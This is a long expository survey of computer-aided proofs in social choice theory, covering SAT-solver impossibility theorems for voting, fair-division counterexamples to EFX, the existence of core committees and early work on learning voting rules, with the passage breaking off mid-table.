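Suppose voter 1's true ranking is *a-b-c* and voter 2 reports *c-b-a*. One strategyproofness clause requires that either *c* loses when voter 1 reports truthfully or *b* loses when voter 1 reports *b-a-c*. Otherwise, voter 1 could get *b* instead of *c* by lying. There is one clause for each combination of 2 voters, 36 profiles, 6 ballots and 3 pairs of alternatives, which makes 1,296. A sixth of them compare a ballot with itself and are redundant.

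The solver makes an assumption and follows its consequences instead of trying every combination of true and false. Suppose it assumes that *c* wins in the example. Voter 1 likes *c* least, so she would gain from any ballot that changed the winner. *c* must therefore win whatever she reports, as long as voter 2 reports *c-b-a*. Now consider a voter 2 who truly ranks *c-a-b*. He could get *c* by reporting *c-b-a*, so the rule must also elect *c* when he is honest. This means *c* wins whenever voter 2 ranks it first, which settles 12 of the 36 profiles. When such a chain ends in a contradiction, the solver drops the assumption, records what caused the conflict and tries something else. Here every path ends in a contradiction, so no rule meets all five demands.

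Tang and Lin also had a program list the rules that remain when they dropped some of the demands. There are 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, social choice functions for two voters and three alternatives. Only 17 of them are monotonic, as every strategyproof rule must be. Three always elect the same alternative, two are dictatorships, and the other twelve never elect one of the three alternatives. Each of these twelve follows voter 1's preference between the remaining two, follows voter 2's, or elects a fixed one of the two unless both voters prefer the other. All 17 are strategyproof, so they are the only strategyproof rules for two voters and three alternatives.

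The same experiment with Arrow's conditions led Tang and Lin to a new theorem. When they kept only independence of irrelevant alternatives, 94 of the 10²⁸ social welfare functions remained. Two copy one voter's ranking, two reverse it, six are constant, and 84 switch between two rankings that differ in the order of a single pair. Tang and Lin guessed that something similar holds for any number of voters and alternatives, and proved a theorem that implies Arrow's. They concluded that the impossibility comes mostly from independence itself rather than from its conflict with unanimity.

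### From two voters to any number

The part of the proof done by hand goes from a large election to a smaller one. Suppose a rule for three voters is strategyproof, lets every alternative win and has no dictator. Having voter 3 always copy voter 1's ballot gives a rule for two voters. If voter 1 could gain under the new rule by casting a false ballot, then under the old rule two voters with the same true ranking could both switch to that ballot and get a winner they prefer. If they switch one after the other, at least one switch must improve the outcome for them. The voter who makes that switch manipulates the old rule, so it is not strategyproof, contrary to assumption. The harder part is to show that, for at least one choice of whom voter 3 copies, the new rule has no dictator.

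To reduce the election to three alternatives, suppose every voter ranks the others last, in a fixed order. The winner then comes from those three. If every choice of three alternatives produced a dictator, these dictators would all have to be the same voter, who would also be a dictator in the full election.

Endriss concedes that such lemmas can be almost as hard to prove as the theorem. He argues that a result for the small case is still strong evidence for the general one, because the lemmas, unlike the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, are not surprising.

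### Turning the solver's answer into an argument

A solver's output of "unsatisfiable" doesn't explain why the clauses contradict each other. To find the reason, researchers use a second program that removes clauses until it reaches a minimal unsatisfiable set, whose clauses contradict each other but would no longer do so if any one were removed. Geist and Peters demonstrate this in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory* with an exercise on three voters and three alternatives. The axioms are strategyproofness and the majority criterion, under which an alternative wins if more than half the voters rank it first. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem already implies that no rule meets both. The formula has 12,048 clauses, but the contradiction needs only about ten, which concern five of the 216 profiles.

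| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a-b-c | b-a-c | c-a-b | none possible |
| 2 | a-b-c | b-a-c | a-b-c | *a*, by majority |
| 3 | a-b-c | b-c-a | c-a-b | must be *b* |
| 4 | a-b-c | c-a-b | c-a-b | *c*, by majority |
| 5 | b-a-c | b-c-a | c-a-b | *b*, by majority |

If *a* won at profile 3, voter 2 could report *c-a-b*, which leads to profile 4 and elects *c*, whom he prefers. If *c* won there, voter 1 could report *b-a-c*, which leads to profile 5 and elects *b*, whom she prefers. So *b* wins at profile 3. At profile 1, *b* cannot win, because voter 3 would report *a-b-c* and get *a* at profile 2. *a* and *c* cannot win either, because voter 2 would report *b-c-a* and get his favourite, *b*, at profile 3. Nobody can win at profile 1, so no such rule exists.

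### New theorems

Tang and Lin needed new lemmas for each theorem, but Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, proved a single lemma that covers every axiom of a certain logical form. They studied how a person who ranks single objects should rank sets of them, a question that arises when a voter expects a tie. The principle of dominance requires that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. The principle of independence requires that if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both does not reverse the order. In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that no ranking of sets satisfies both principles when there are six or more objects.

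Their short proof numbers the objects from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The two principles together imply that a set is exactly as good as the pair made up of its best and worst members. If {3} were better than {2, 5}, adding 6 to both would make {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}, and therefore {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. This contradicts dominance, because the larger set adds a better object. Hence {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}, and so better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}, which also contradicts dominance, because the larger set only adds a worse object.

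Geist and Endriss took 20 axioms from the literature and had a solver check all of their roughly one million combinations for up to eight objects. It found 84 impossibility theorems, not counting those whose axioms include a smaller incompatible set. Some were new, including one about a set of axioms that a 2000 paper had called consistent. Another economist had corrected that paper in 2003 but had not noticed that the axioms were incompatible.

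Felix Brandt and Christian Geist studied voting rules that may return several tied winners. They assumed that voters expect some fixed order to break the tie but do not know which. A voter then prefers one set of winners to another only if the first set leads to an outcome at least as good under every such order. For example, a voter who ranks *a-b-c* prefers a tie between *a* and *b* to one between *b* and *c*, but cannot rank a tie between *a* and *c* against *b* alone. In 2016 they proved that with at least five alternatives and seven voters, no strategyproof rule of this kind treats alternatives alike, uses only the results of head-to-head majority votes, and never elects an alternative that everybody ranks below some other. Seven voters can rank five alternatives in about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ combinations, but these produce only 1,024 patterns of majority results, so the formula needs variables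 only for the patterns.

Strategic voters can also gain by staying home. Suppose three voters rank *a-b-c*, four rank *b-c-a* and five rank *c-a-b*. Under instant-runoff voting, *a* drops out first, and *b* beats *c* by 7 to 5. If two more voters who rank *a-b-c* turn up, *b* drops out instead, and *c* beats *a* by 9 to 5. Their votes change the winner from their second choice to their last. Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four alternatives and 25 voters, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one sometimes gives a voter a worse outcome for voting than for staying home.

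Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the number of voters needed for the impossibility from 25 to 12. It cannot go any lower, because for four alternatives and up to 11 voters the solver constructed a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner and never gives voters a worse result for voting than for abstaining. In 99.8 per cent of cases, this rule is compatible with maximin, an existing rule that elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

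For 12 voters and four alternatives, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ profiles, too many to write down. Brandt and colleagues first considered only rules that use the margins of the head-to-head votes, and the solver found a contradiction. The profiles in that contradiction contained only 10 of the 24 possible rankings, so they then wrote a formula that covered all rules but only profiles built from those 10 rankings. It was also unsatisfiable. This proved the theorem, because a rule that fails on these profiles fails in general. The proof is short enough to read, partly because it uses a symmetry that earlier proofs did not use.

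A solver can also handle lotteries, although there are infinitely many. In Gibbard's 1977 theorem, a misreport is manipulation if it benefits the voter under some utilities that fit the voter's ranking. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, count it only if it benefits the voter under all such utilities, which makes strategyproofness much easier to achieve. They also require efficiency, which means that the rule never picks a lottery if another is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody, whatever utilities fit the rankings. An example with four voters, who may rank alternatives as tied, shows that this demand rules out some lotteries.

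| Voter | Likes best | Then | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c | | b, d |
| 2 | b, d | | a, c |
| 3 | a, d | b | c |
| 4 | b, c | a | d |

Random serial dictatorship puts the voters in random order, and each in turn narrows the remaining alternatives to those they like best. Here it elects *a* and *b* with probability 7/24 each, and *c* and *d* with probability 5/24 each. A coin toss between *a* and *b* is just as good for voters 1 and 2 and better for voters 3 and 4.

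Brandl and colleagues proved that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike is both efficient and strategyproof in this weak sense. They used an SMT solver, which also accepts statements about real numbers, such as an inequality between two sums of probabilities. The full problem had about a million profiles, which was too many, so they started from one profile at which random serial dictatorship is inefficient and included only about 10,000 profiles that voters could reach from it in at most four misreports. The theorem depends on ballots with ties, because random dictatorship meets all the demands if every voter submits a strict ranking.

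Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, applied the method to committees of *k* members, where voters tick the candidates they approve of. A proportional rule tries to give every large enough group of voters its share of the seats, which tempts voters to leave a popular candidate off the ballot so that they appear less represented than they are. Peters proved that no rule can be proportional and strategyproof and also meet a weak efficiency condition if *k* is at least 3, there are more than *k* candidates, and *k* divides the number of voters. When *k* does not divide the number of voters, the solver found rules that meet all the demands, though nobody knows a short description of them. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) proves a related theorem for elections in which voters approve parties. The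 solver handled the case of three seats, four parties and six voters.

### When the outcome is a ranking

A hiring committee may need to rank the applicants instead of choosing a single winner, in case its first choice declines. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, asks whether a rule for producing such rankings can be strategyproof. Lederer wrote the first version of the paper with Manuel Eberl.

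The answer depends on how voters compare rankings. Lederer uses the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings order differently. A voter prefers the outcome closer to her true ranking. The Kemeny rule, a popular method, picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. Lederer's example compares two possible outcomes for five voters who rank four alternatives.

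| Voter | Ballot | Distance to d-a-b-c | Distance to c-d-a-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a-b-c-d | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | c-d-a-b | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | d-b-a-c | 1 | 4 |
| 4, honest | b-c-d-a | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | a-d-c-b | 2 | 3 |
| Total, voter 4 honest | | 13 | 14 |
| 4, false | c-b-d-a | 5 | 2 |
| Total, voter 4 lying | | 14 | 13 |

If voter 4 votes honestly, the rule returns *d-a-b-c*, which differs from her true ranking on four pairs. If she swaps *b* and *c* on her ballot, it returns *c-d-a-b*, which differs from her true ranking on only three.

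The Kemeny rule is strategyproof for three or fewer alternatives if it breaks ties suitably. Lederer's theorem covers larger cases and adds two mild conditions, anonymity (the outcome does not depend on who cast which ballot) and unanimity (as in Arrow's theorem). No rule that satisfies both is strategyproof if there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four.

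The solver settled two base cases, one with five alternatives and two voters and the other with four alternatives and four voters. In the first, each voter has 120 possible rankings. Because of anonymity, only the combination of ballots matters, which leaves 7,260 profiles. The formula includes variables only for outcomes that respect unanimity, but it still has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses. The solver took less than a minute on each case.

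Lederer then extends the result by hand. To cover more alternatives, Lederer has every voter rank the extra ones last in the same order. Unanimity forces the rule to do the same, so the extra alternatives never affect any distance. To cover more voters, Lederer copies every voter the same number of times, and the copies change their ballots one at a time, as in the argument for two voters with the same ranking. This covers only multiples of the original number of voters, which is why the result has conditions on even numbers and multiples of four. Some such condition is needed, because with four alternatives and three or five voters, the solver found rules that meet all the demands. With at least five alternatives, the impossibility extends to odd numbers of three or more voters if unanimity is strengthened to require that the outcome rank *x* above *y* whenever all voters but one do.

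The other conditions are also necessary. A rule that always returns the same ranking is strategyproof and anonymous, and a dictatorship is strategyproof and unanimous. The theorem would be false if it only ruled out dictators instead of requiring anonymity, because economists have constructed strategyproof and unanimous rules that have no dictator but treat voters unequally.

If voters can sometimes gain by lying under every acceptable rule, a designer may want to know how much they can gain. Lederer counts the pairs of alternatives that the outcome orders as the voter truly does, and divides the count after the voter's best lie by the count after an honest vote. With ten alternatives, this ratio can be at least 35 under the Kemeny rule. Under rules such as the Borda count it has no limit, because a voter who agrees with the honest outcome on no pair can sometimes gain by lying. Under a rule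 that orders alternatives by the worst position any voter gives them, the ratio is at most eight. These are worst cases, and Lederer's figures do not show how often they occur.

### Can anyone check such a proof?

An error could enter through the code that writes the formula, through the solver or through the hand-made lemmas. Where the minimal contradiction is small, people can simply read it. The sizes vary widely:

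| Theorem | Voters and alternatives | Profiles in the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Strategyproofness and the majority criterion | 3 and 3 | 5 |
| Efficiency and strategyproofness for lotteries | 4 and 4 | 47 |
| Strategyproof rankings that follow the majority | 3 or 4 and 4 | nearly 100 |
| Strategyproof, anonymous and unanimous rankings | 2 and 5 | about 200 |
| Strategyproof, anonymous and unanimous rankings | 4 and 4 | thousands |

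For the case with 200 profiles, Lederer had a program translate the contradiction into prose. The result is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness more than 3,000 times. Lederer calls checking it by hand "extremely tedious" and offers no readable version of the last case.

The theorem in the third row concerns rules that must return the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences form one. Lederer also proved it by hand for nine voters, using only 12 profiles, so the smallest election does not always have the shortest proof.

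For long proofs, researchers use a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules. Brandl and colleagues used Isabelle to check their 47-profile proof. Lederer's Isabelle proof starts from the axioms and covers both base cases and the lemmas. Readers then need to trust only Isabelle and the formal wording of the axioms.

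Proof assistants are also useful for ordinary proofs. In 2009, Nipkow formalised Arrow's theorem, derived the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from it, and discussed gaps he had found in the published literature.

Until recently, formalizing proofs took an expert a long time. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for economics and computation in which language models write the code. By July 2026 it contained 986,391 lines and complete formal versions of 20 papers, 14 of them Garg's own. The other six include Alvin Roth's 1982 paper on the incentives in matching. Formalizing one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription.

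Lean guarantees that the proofs are correct, but not that a language model has translated a paper's theorem correctly, and Garg reports that most errors occur in translation. The library therefore collects each paper's definitions and theorems in one short file, which people and another language model compare with the original. Xiaohui Bei and colleagues have independently built another library, EconCSLib, in which human experts write the main definitions and statements and language models help only with the proofs. This is slower, but it leaves the translation, which Lean cannot check, to experts.

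### Where the method stops

In principle, a solver can find any impossibility that follows from a finite case. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) notes that the formula becomes unsatisfiable once it includes enough voters and candidates. In practice, that formula may be far too large to solve, since each additional voter multiplies the number of profiles by the number of possible rankings. The researchers who proved the no-show and lottery theorems had to guess which small part of the problem contained the contradiction.

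Small cases are not always a reliable guide. Tang and Lin wrote that theorems that hold in small cases are "extremely likely to be true in general", but Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, found a conjecture that holds in small cases and fails in general. It concerns two ways of resolving majority cycles. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest victory in every cycle, and any alternative left undefeated is a possible winner. Simple Stable Voting goes through the pairs of alternatives from the largest margin to the smallest, and elects the first *x* that would also win if its opponent *y* had not stood. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit had conjectured that whenever no two margins are equal, Simple Stable Voting elects one of Split Cycle's possible winners. Several research groups looked for a counterexample by hand and by random sampling, and found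 none.

A SAT solver proved the conjecture for six alternatives and found a counterexample for seven. Seven alternatives produce 21 head-to-head contests, each of which can go either way, and their margins can come in any order of size. That makes about 10²⁶ cases, so random sampling unsurprisingly missed the exceptions.

Geist and Peters write that outside the ranking of sets, researchers usually have to form the conjectures themselves, and that the proving can seldom reasonably be called automatic. Chatterjee and Sen, in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014), object that some existing proofs of the classic theorems are more insightful than the computational ones. This is a fair criticism of a new proof of Arrow's theorem, since economists already had several good ones. It has less force against the no-show result, where the solver supplied the exact threshold and a readable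 proof. Lederer's theorem for four voters and four alternatives, however, still has no explanation that a person could follow.

Other kinds of solver avoid some of these limits. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2025) studies a fairness condition for committees that depends only on the share of voters who cast each ballot. The shares are variables in a mixed integer program, so one computation covers electorates of every size. Running time still limits the number of candidates. The computation took up to two and a half hours on a laptop for seven candidates and three seats, and had not finished after three days for eight candidates and four seats.

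## What has computer search shown about fair division and committee elections?

The impossibility theorems discussed so far depend on how a rule behaves across many preference profiles. A rule can also fail at a single profile, because no outcome there has the property the designer wants. If no division of an estate is fair given three heirs' preferences, no rule can find a fair one, even if all three report their preferences honestly. For two well-known properties, one for dividing goods and one for electing committees, researchers long did not know whether an outcome with the property always exists. In 2026 they answered both questions, except for one important case of the division problem.

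### Envy-freeness up to any good

Some envy is unavoidable when goods cannot be split. If two people want the same painting, whoever goes without it will envy the other. A division is envy-free up to any good (EFX) if one person's envy of another would always disappear after removing any single good from the other's bundle, even the least valuable one.

Suppose Mia and Lea must divide a bicycle, a camera and a mug, which each of them values at 60, 50 and 5. If Mia gets the bicycle and the mug, Lea has 50 and envies Mia's 65. Lea would still envy Mia without the mug, because the bicycle alone is worth 60, so the division is not EFX. It meets only a weaker condition, envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which requires that removing some good would end the envy, as removing the bicycle does here. If Lea gets the camera and the mug instead, she has 55 and envies Mia's 60, but removing Mia's only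 good ends the envy, so this division is EFX.

EF1 divisions always exist, and a computer can find one quickly. EFX divisions always exist for two people, who can use a version of "I cut, you choose". One person splits the goods into two bundles, either of which she could accept under EFX, and the other takes the bundle he prefers. Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury, Jugal Garg and Kurt Mehlhorn proved EFX divisions also exist for three people with additive values, meaning a bundle's value is the sum of its goods' values.

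Ioannis Caragiannis, who proposed EFX with colleagues in 2016, calls it "the property that we have that is closest to fairness" in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026). The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia said it had succeeded cake cutting as "fair division's biggest problem". According to the University of Illinois' *The Mathematics of Impossible Fairness*, more than 1,000 papers have explored special cases and variants.

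### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Akrami, Mayorov and colleagues (2026), in *A Counterexample to EFX n ≥ 3 Agents*, applied a SAT solver to the question. They allowed any values for bundles, including non-additive ones, as long as adding a good never made a bundle worse.

EFX depends only on how each person ranks the bundles. Eight goods form 256 bundles, counting the empty one, and these make 32,640 pairs. For three people, the formula therefore has 97,920 variables, one for each person and pair, showing which bundle that person values less. Some clauses force each person's comparisons to form a consistent ranking. For each of the 5,796 ways to give everybody at least one good, another clause requires that somebody still envies somebody else after some good is removed from the other's bundle. A solution to the formula is therefore a counterexample to EFX, and if the solver proves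 that there is no solution, an EFX division always exists for three people and eight goods.

The researchers expected the solver to find contradictions. It took half a second for six goods and about 30 hours for seven, where it produced a proof of about 35 gigabytes. A search with eight goods looked hopeless, so they planned to split it into 128 cases, using seven comparisons that the solver had settled early in the last stage of the seven-good proof. They tried a few of these cases at random, and after about 20 hours one returned a counterexample.

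Three independent programs went through every division of the eight goods and confirmed that none is EFX, a check that takes seconds. The seven-good result was harder to verify, so a separate program checked the solver's proof, and the researchers showed in Lean that the formula expresses the question correctly. The current version of their paper also proves the seven-good case by hand and extends the counterexample to any group of three or more people, provided there are at least five more goods than people.

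### A counterexample that people can read

The solver's answer filled three tables of 256 rows each, which gave no hint of why every division fails. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations*, published one that fits in a few lines, and they have since joined the other group's paper. The eight goods are two As, two Bs, two Cs, one x and one y. Any single good is worth 1 to everybody. The first person values pairs as follows:

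| | A | B | C | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x | 4 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| y | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |

A larger bundle is worth 7 if it contains a B, a C and either an A or the x. Otherwise it is worth as much as its best pair. The other two people use the same table with the letters rotated. The second person's table has C, A and B in place of A, B and C, respectively, and the third person's has B, C and A.

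Suppose the first person gets A and y, the second gets both Cs and x, and the third gets an A and both Bs. The second person's bundle is worth 4 to her, and the third person's is worth 5 to her even without one of the Bs, so the division is not EFX. Giving her that B fixes this, but then the first person values the second person's bundle at 7 even without one C, and their own at only 6. Mackenzie and Suzuki show by a short case analysis that every division fails in a similar way.

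Akrami and colleagues report that they found the short counterexample in their paper through long exchanges with two language models, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, starting from the solver's tables. The researchers made suggestions, such as looking for symmetries between the three people, and the models wrote and refined formulas for an SMT solver until they had a simpler counterexample.

The same failure occurs when values are submodular, meaning that a good never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one within it, as a second umbrella is worth less than the first. EFX depends only on how each participant ranks the bundles, so the values can be changed as long as their order stays the same. They are first adjusted slightly so that every extra good raises a bundle's rank. Bundles of rank 1, 2, 3 and so on, counting up from the worst, are then given the values 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.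 Adding a good to a bundle now raises its value by more than any larger bundle containing it could still gain, so the values are submodular. Almost any ranking of bundles can therefore come from submodular values.

A designer who cannot promise EFX can promise something close to it. If values are submodular, some division always gives each person a bundle they value at least half as much as anybody else's after the removal of any good. No rule can guarantee more than about 96 per cent. Ryoga Mahara proved that with *n* people, EFX can always be achieved by leaving out at most *n* − 2 goods. In the example, the division becomes EFX if one of the third person's Bs goes to nobody.

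### What remains open when values add up

None of these counterexamples has additive values. The table shows results known at the end of November 2026, taken mainly from the survey in *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026).

| Values | People | Goods | Does an EFX division always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 2 | any number | yes |
| Any | *n* ≥ 3 | up to *n* + 3 | yes |
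| Any | 3 | 7 | yes |
| Any | *n* ≥ 4 | *n* + 4 | open |
| Any, or only submodular | *n* ≥ 3 | *n* + 5 or more | no |
| Additive | 3 | any number | yes |
| Additive, at most three different sets of values | any number | any number | yes |
| Additive, each good worth one of two amounts | any number | any number | yes |
| Additive | 4 | up to 9 | yes |
| Additive, all other cases | 4 or more | | open |

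With three people, an EFX division always exists if one of them has additive values, whatever the others want. For that person, the values of the two parts add up to the same total however the goods are split, so the better part of one split is never worth less than the worse part of another. Other values can lack this property. Someone with a red and a blue pair of shoes can split them by colour into two useful parts, or into left and right shoes, which makes both parts useless. Alkassar and colleagues extended the guarantee to some cases where nobody has additive values. They found the first of their two proofs with the help of an AI model.

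Additive values are harder for solvers because they involve amounts, not only rankings. Zhang (2026) explains in *EFX Allocations for Three Agents and Seven or Eight Chores* that the proof for four people and nine goods splits the possible values into 36,152 regions and uses a solver to rule out a counterexample in each. Zhang studied chores, where nobody may envy another person after dropping any one chore from their own list, and used a solver to show that three people with additive costs can always divide seven or eight chores without such envy.

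*EFX for Additive Chores* (He and Tao, 2026) shows that, for any number of people from four up, there are additive costs for which no EFX division of the chores exists. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations*, which challenges AI models to find a counterexample for goods, takes this as some evidence that one exists. The evidence is weak, because chores are already known to behave worse than goods. When each item has one of two values, there is always a division of goods that is both EFX and efficient, but for chores with four people, sometimes no division is both.

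The open case matters in practice because asking for one number per good is the simplest way to collect preferences. With three people, a rule that collects preferences this way can guarantee EFX. With four people and a dozen goods, a computer can try all 16.8 million divisions and will probably find an EFX division, but the designer cannot guarantee one. If people can report a value for every bundle, even weaker guarantees can fail. With additive values, some division is always both EF1 and Pareto optimal (no other division is better for somebody and worse for nobody). *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (Teh, 2026) shows that with submodular values this can fail for two people and eight goods. It cannot fail with seven goods or fewer, provided every extra good adds some value.

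### The core of a committee election

The last section described elections in which *n* voters use approval ballots to choose a committee of *k* members. A group of *n*/*k* voters deserves one seat, a group twice that size deserves two, and so on. A committee is in the core if no group could fill the seats it deserves with candidates such that every member of the group approves of more of them than of the whole committee's members.

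Berker and colleagues illustrate this with six voters and three seats, so two voters deserve a seat.

| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 and 3 | b, d |
| 4 and 5 | b, e |
| 6 | d, e |

The committee of *a*, *c* and *e* is not in the core. Voters 2 to 5 deserve two seats and would all prefer *b* and *e*. Voters 2 and 3 would have one approved candidate instead of none, and voters 4 and 5 would have two instead of one. The committee of *b*, *d* and *e* is in the core, because only voter 1 could do better, and a single voter is too few to deserve a seat.

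Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced this property in 2017. Every known voting rule violated it in some election, but nobody had found an election in which every committee violated it.

### Why the search used integer programming

A SAT formula would have to fix the number of voters, so no finite series of SAT results could show that a core committee always exists. Even if a solver found no counterexample with six voters, there might still be one with seven or twelve. Any counterexample with six voters would give one with twelve by copying each voter.

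The mixed integer program of Berker and colleagues avoids this by working with each ballot's share of the voters. For every possible committee, it also has to choose a rival slate of candidates. It then looks for the election that comes closest to having no core committee, as follows:

1. For each committee, it subtracts the share of voters that the rival slate needs from the share who prefer it.
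2. It takes the lowest of these differences over all committees.
3. It chooses the ballot shares and the rival slates to make this lowest difference as large as possible.

If the result were zero or more, the core would be empty in some election. With seven candidates and three seats, the program needs 2,205 yes-or-no variables to choose the rival slates. With eight candidates and four seats, the case the solver could not finish, it needs 11,340.

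The result was negative in every case with up to seven candidates, so all these elections have a core committee, however many voters there are. For *k* seats it was always −1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), whatever the number of candidates. With three seats this is −1/12. An election with four equal groups of voters, each approving only its own candidate, gives this value. One group gets nothing, but it has only a quarter of the voters, which is 1/12 less than the third it would need.

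Around the same time, Dominik Peters proved that core committees exist in any election with up to eight seats or up to 15 candidates. He used proportional approval voting, a rule that Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. Each voter adds 1 to a committee's total for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the committee with the highest total wins. With nine seats, the rule can choose a committee outside the core. Peters's result covers every case that Berker and colleagues had computed. But their program does not depend on a particular voting rule, and it revealed the pattern.

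### Payments that prove a committee is in the core

In September 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that every election has a core committee. Their earlier paper, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026), had covered elections with at most seven different ballots. The general proof did not come from a computer search, though it uses the duality of linear programs. It relies on imaginary payments from voters to the winners they approve:

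- Each voter has a budget of 1, pays some of it to approved winners, and keeps the rest as a reserve.
- A voter's reserve is at least as large as any single payment he or she makes.
- The supporters of any losing candidate have less than *n*/*k* in reserve between them.
- No winner receives more than *n*/*k*.

In the example, *n*/*k* is 2 and the winners are *b*, *d* and *e*. Suppose voter 1 pays 1/2 to *b* and keeps 1/2, and every other voter pays 1/3 to each of two winners and keeps 1/3. Then *b* receives 1.83, and *d* and *e* receive 1 each. Only voter 1 supports the losers *a* and *c*, and voter 1 has 1/2 left.

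Payments like these prove that a committee is in the core. Suppose every member of some group prefers a rival slate, and each offers every approved winner on the slate what they already pay that winner, and every approved newcomer their whole reserve. Each member gains more approved newcomers than they lose approved winners, and their reserve is at least as large as any payment they make, so each offers at least 1 in total. The group's offers therefore add up to at least its number of members. But no winner on the slate receives more than *n*/*k*, and every newcomer receives less. The group therefore has fewer than *n*/*k* members per seat on the slate, so it does not deserve that many seats.

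Proportional approval voting corresponds to payments in which each voter divides their budget equally among the winners they approve and the reserve, as in the example. In larger elections this can give a popular winner more than *n*/*k*, so Becker and colleagues allow unequal payments. Their harmonic entropy rule chooses the committee and payments together, keeping the payments as even as possible while meeting every condition except the one about losing candidates. That condition also holds, because if a loser's supporters had *n*/*k* or more in reserve, replacing some winner with that loser would improve the rule's score. Becker and colleagues also checked the existence theorem in Lean.

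They proved the same result for groups that need only slightly more than *n*/(*k* + 1) voters per seat, so the pattern Berker and colleagues found by computation holds for any number of candidates and seats.

A designer can now require a core committee in every approval election, and a computer can find one in polynomial time. Checking whether an arbitrary committee is in the core is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast way to do it. But if an election office publishes the payments along with the result, anyone can confirm by addition that the committee is in the core. Strategic voting remains a problem, because Peters's 2021 theorem applies to any rule that always picks a core committee and meets the theorem's weak efficiency condition.

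## Can a good voting rule be learned from data?

At least one committee always meets the core condition. But many other axioms conflict, so every rule breaks some of them in some elections, and a designer may settle for a rule that does well in most. Researchers have used machine learning to look for such rules by training a program to imitate a rule from examples of its decisions, to elect the candidate who scores highest on a stated measure such as total welfare, or to break as few axioms as possible.

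### Imitating a rule from examples

A designer may be able to say who should win any particular election without being able to state a general rule. Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues (2009), in *The learnability of voting rules*, asked how many such judgements a computer needs to reconstruct the rule. They first assumed it was a scoring rule, such as plurality or the Borda count, which gives a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot.

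Suppose there are three candidates, and a first place is worth 1 point, a second place *s* points and a last place nothing. In an election with five ballots *a-b-c* and three ballots *b-c-a*, the designer picks *a* as the winner. Then *a*'s 5 points must be at least *b*'s 5*s* + 3, so *s* is at most 0.4. In another election, with four ballots *a-b-c* and three *b-c-a*, the designer picks *b*, so *s* is at least 0.25. Every judgement adds linear inequalities like these, and a linear program finds point values that satisfy them all.

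The number of example elections the designer must judge grows only polynomially with the number of voters and candidates. With that many examples, the reconstructed rule will, with high probability, agree with the designer in all but a small share of elections from the same source. Halving the share of disagreements takes about twice as many examples.

Voting trees are much harder to learn. A voting tree is a knockout competition with a fixed bracket. The majority decides each match, and a candidate may enter at several points. With 22 candidates, there is a set of 1,024 patterns of majority results for which every combination of answers is produced by some tree, so knowing the answers for half of the patterns doesn't help predict the rest. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of candidates unless the designer limits the size of the bracket.

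Procaccia and colleagues point out that scoring rules are exactly the rules that treat voters alike, treat candidates alike, and elect a candidate whom two separate groups of voters would each elect. A designer whose judgements have these three properties is therefore using a scoring rule, knowingly or not. If the judgements lack them, the method may fail badly. In large elections, almost no voting rule agrees with any scoring rule in noticeably more than half of all profiles, though most voting rules are arbitrary tables that nobody would propose.

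With neural networks, the designer does not have to choose a narrow family of voting rules first. Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*, trained networks on simulated elections with up to 99 voters and 29 candidates. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, trained theirs on elections with at most 50 voters and 10 candidates, and tested them on elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates. The table shows how often the networks found the right winner. The Copeland rule elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests.

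| Rule imitated | Best network in Anil and Bao | Li and colleagues, larger elections |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1.00 | 0.92 |
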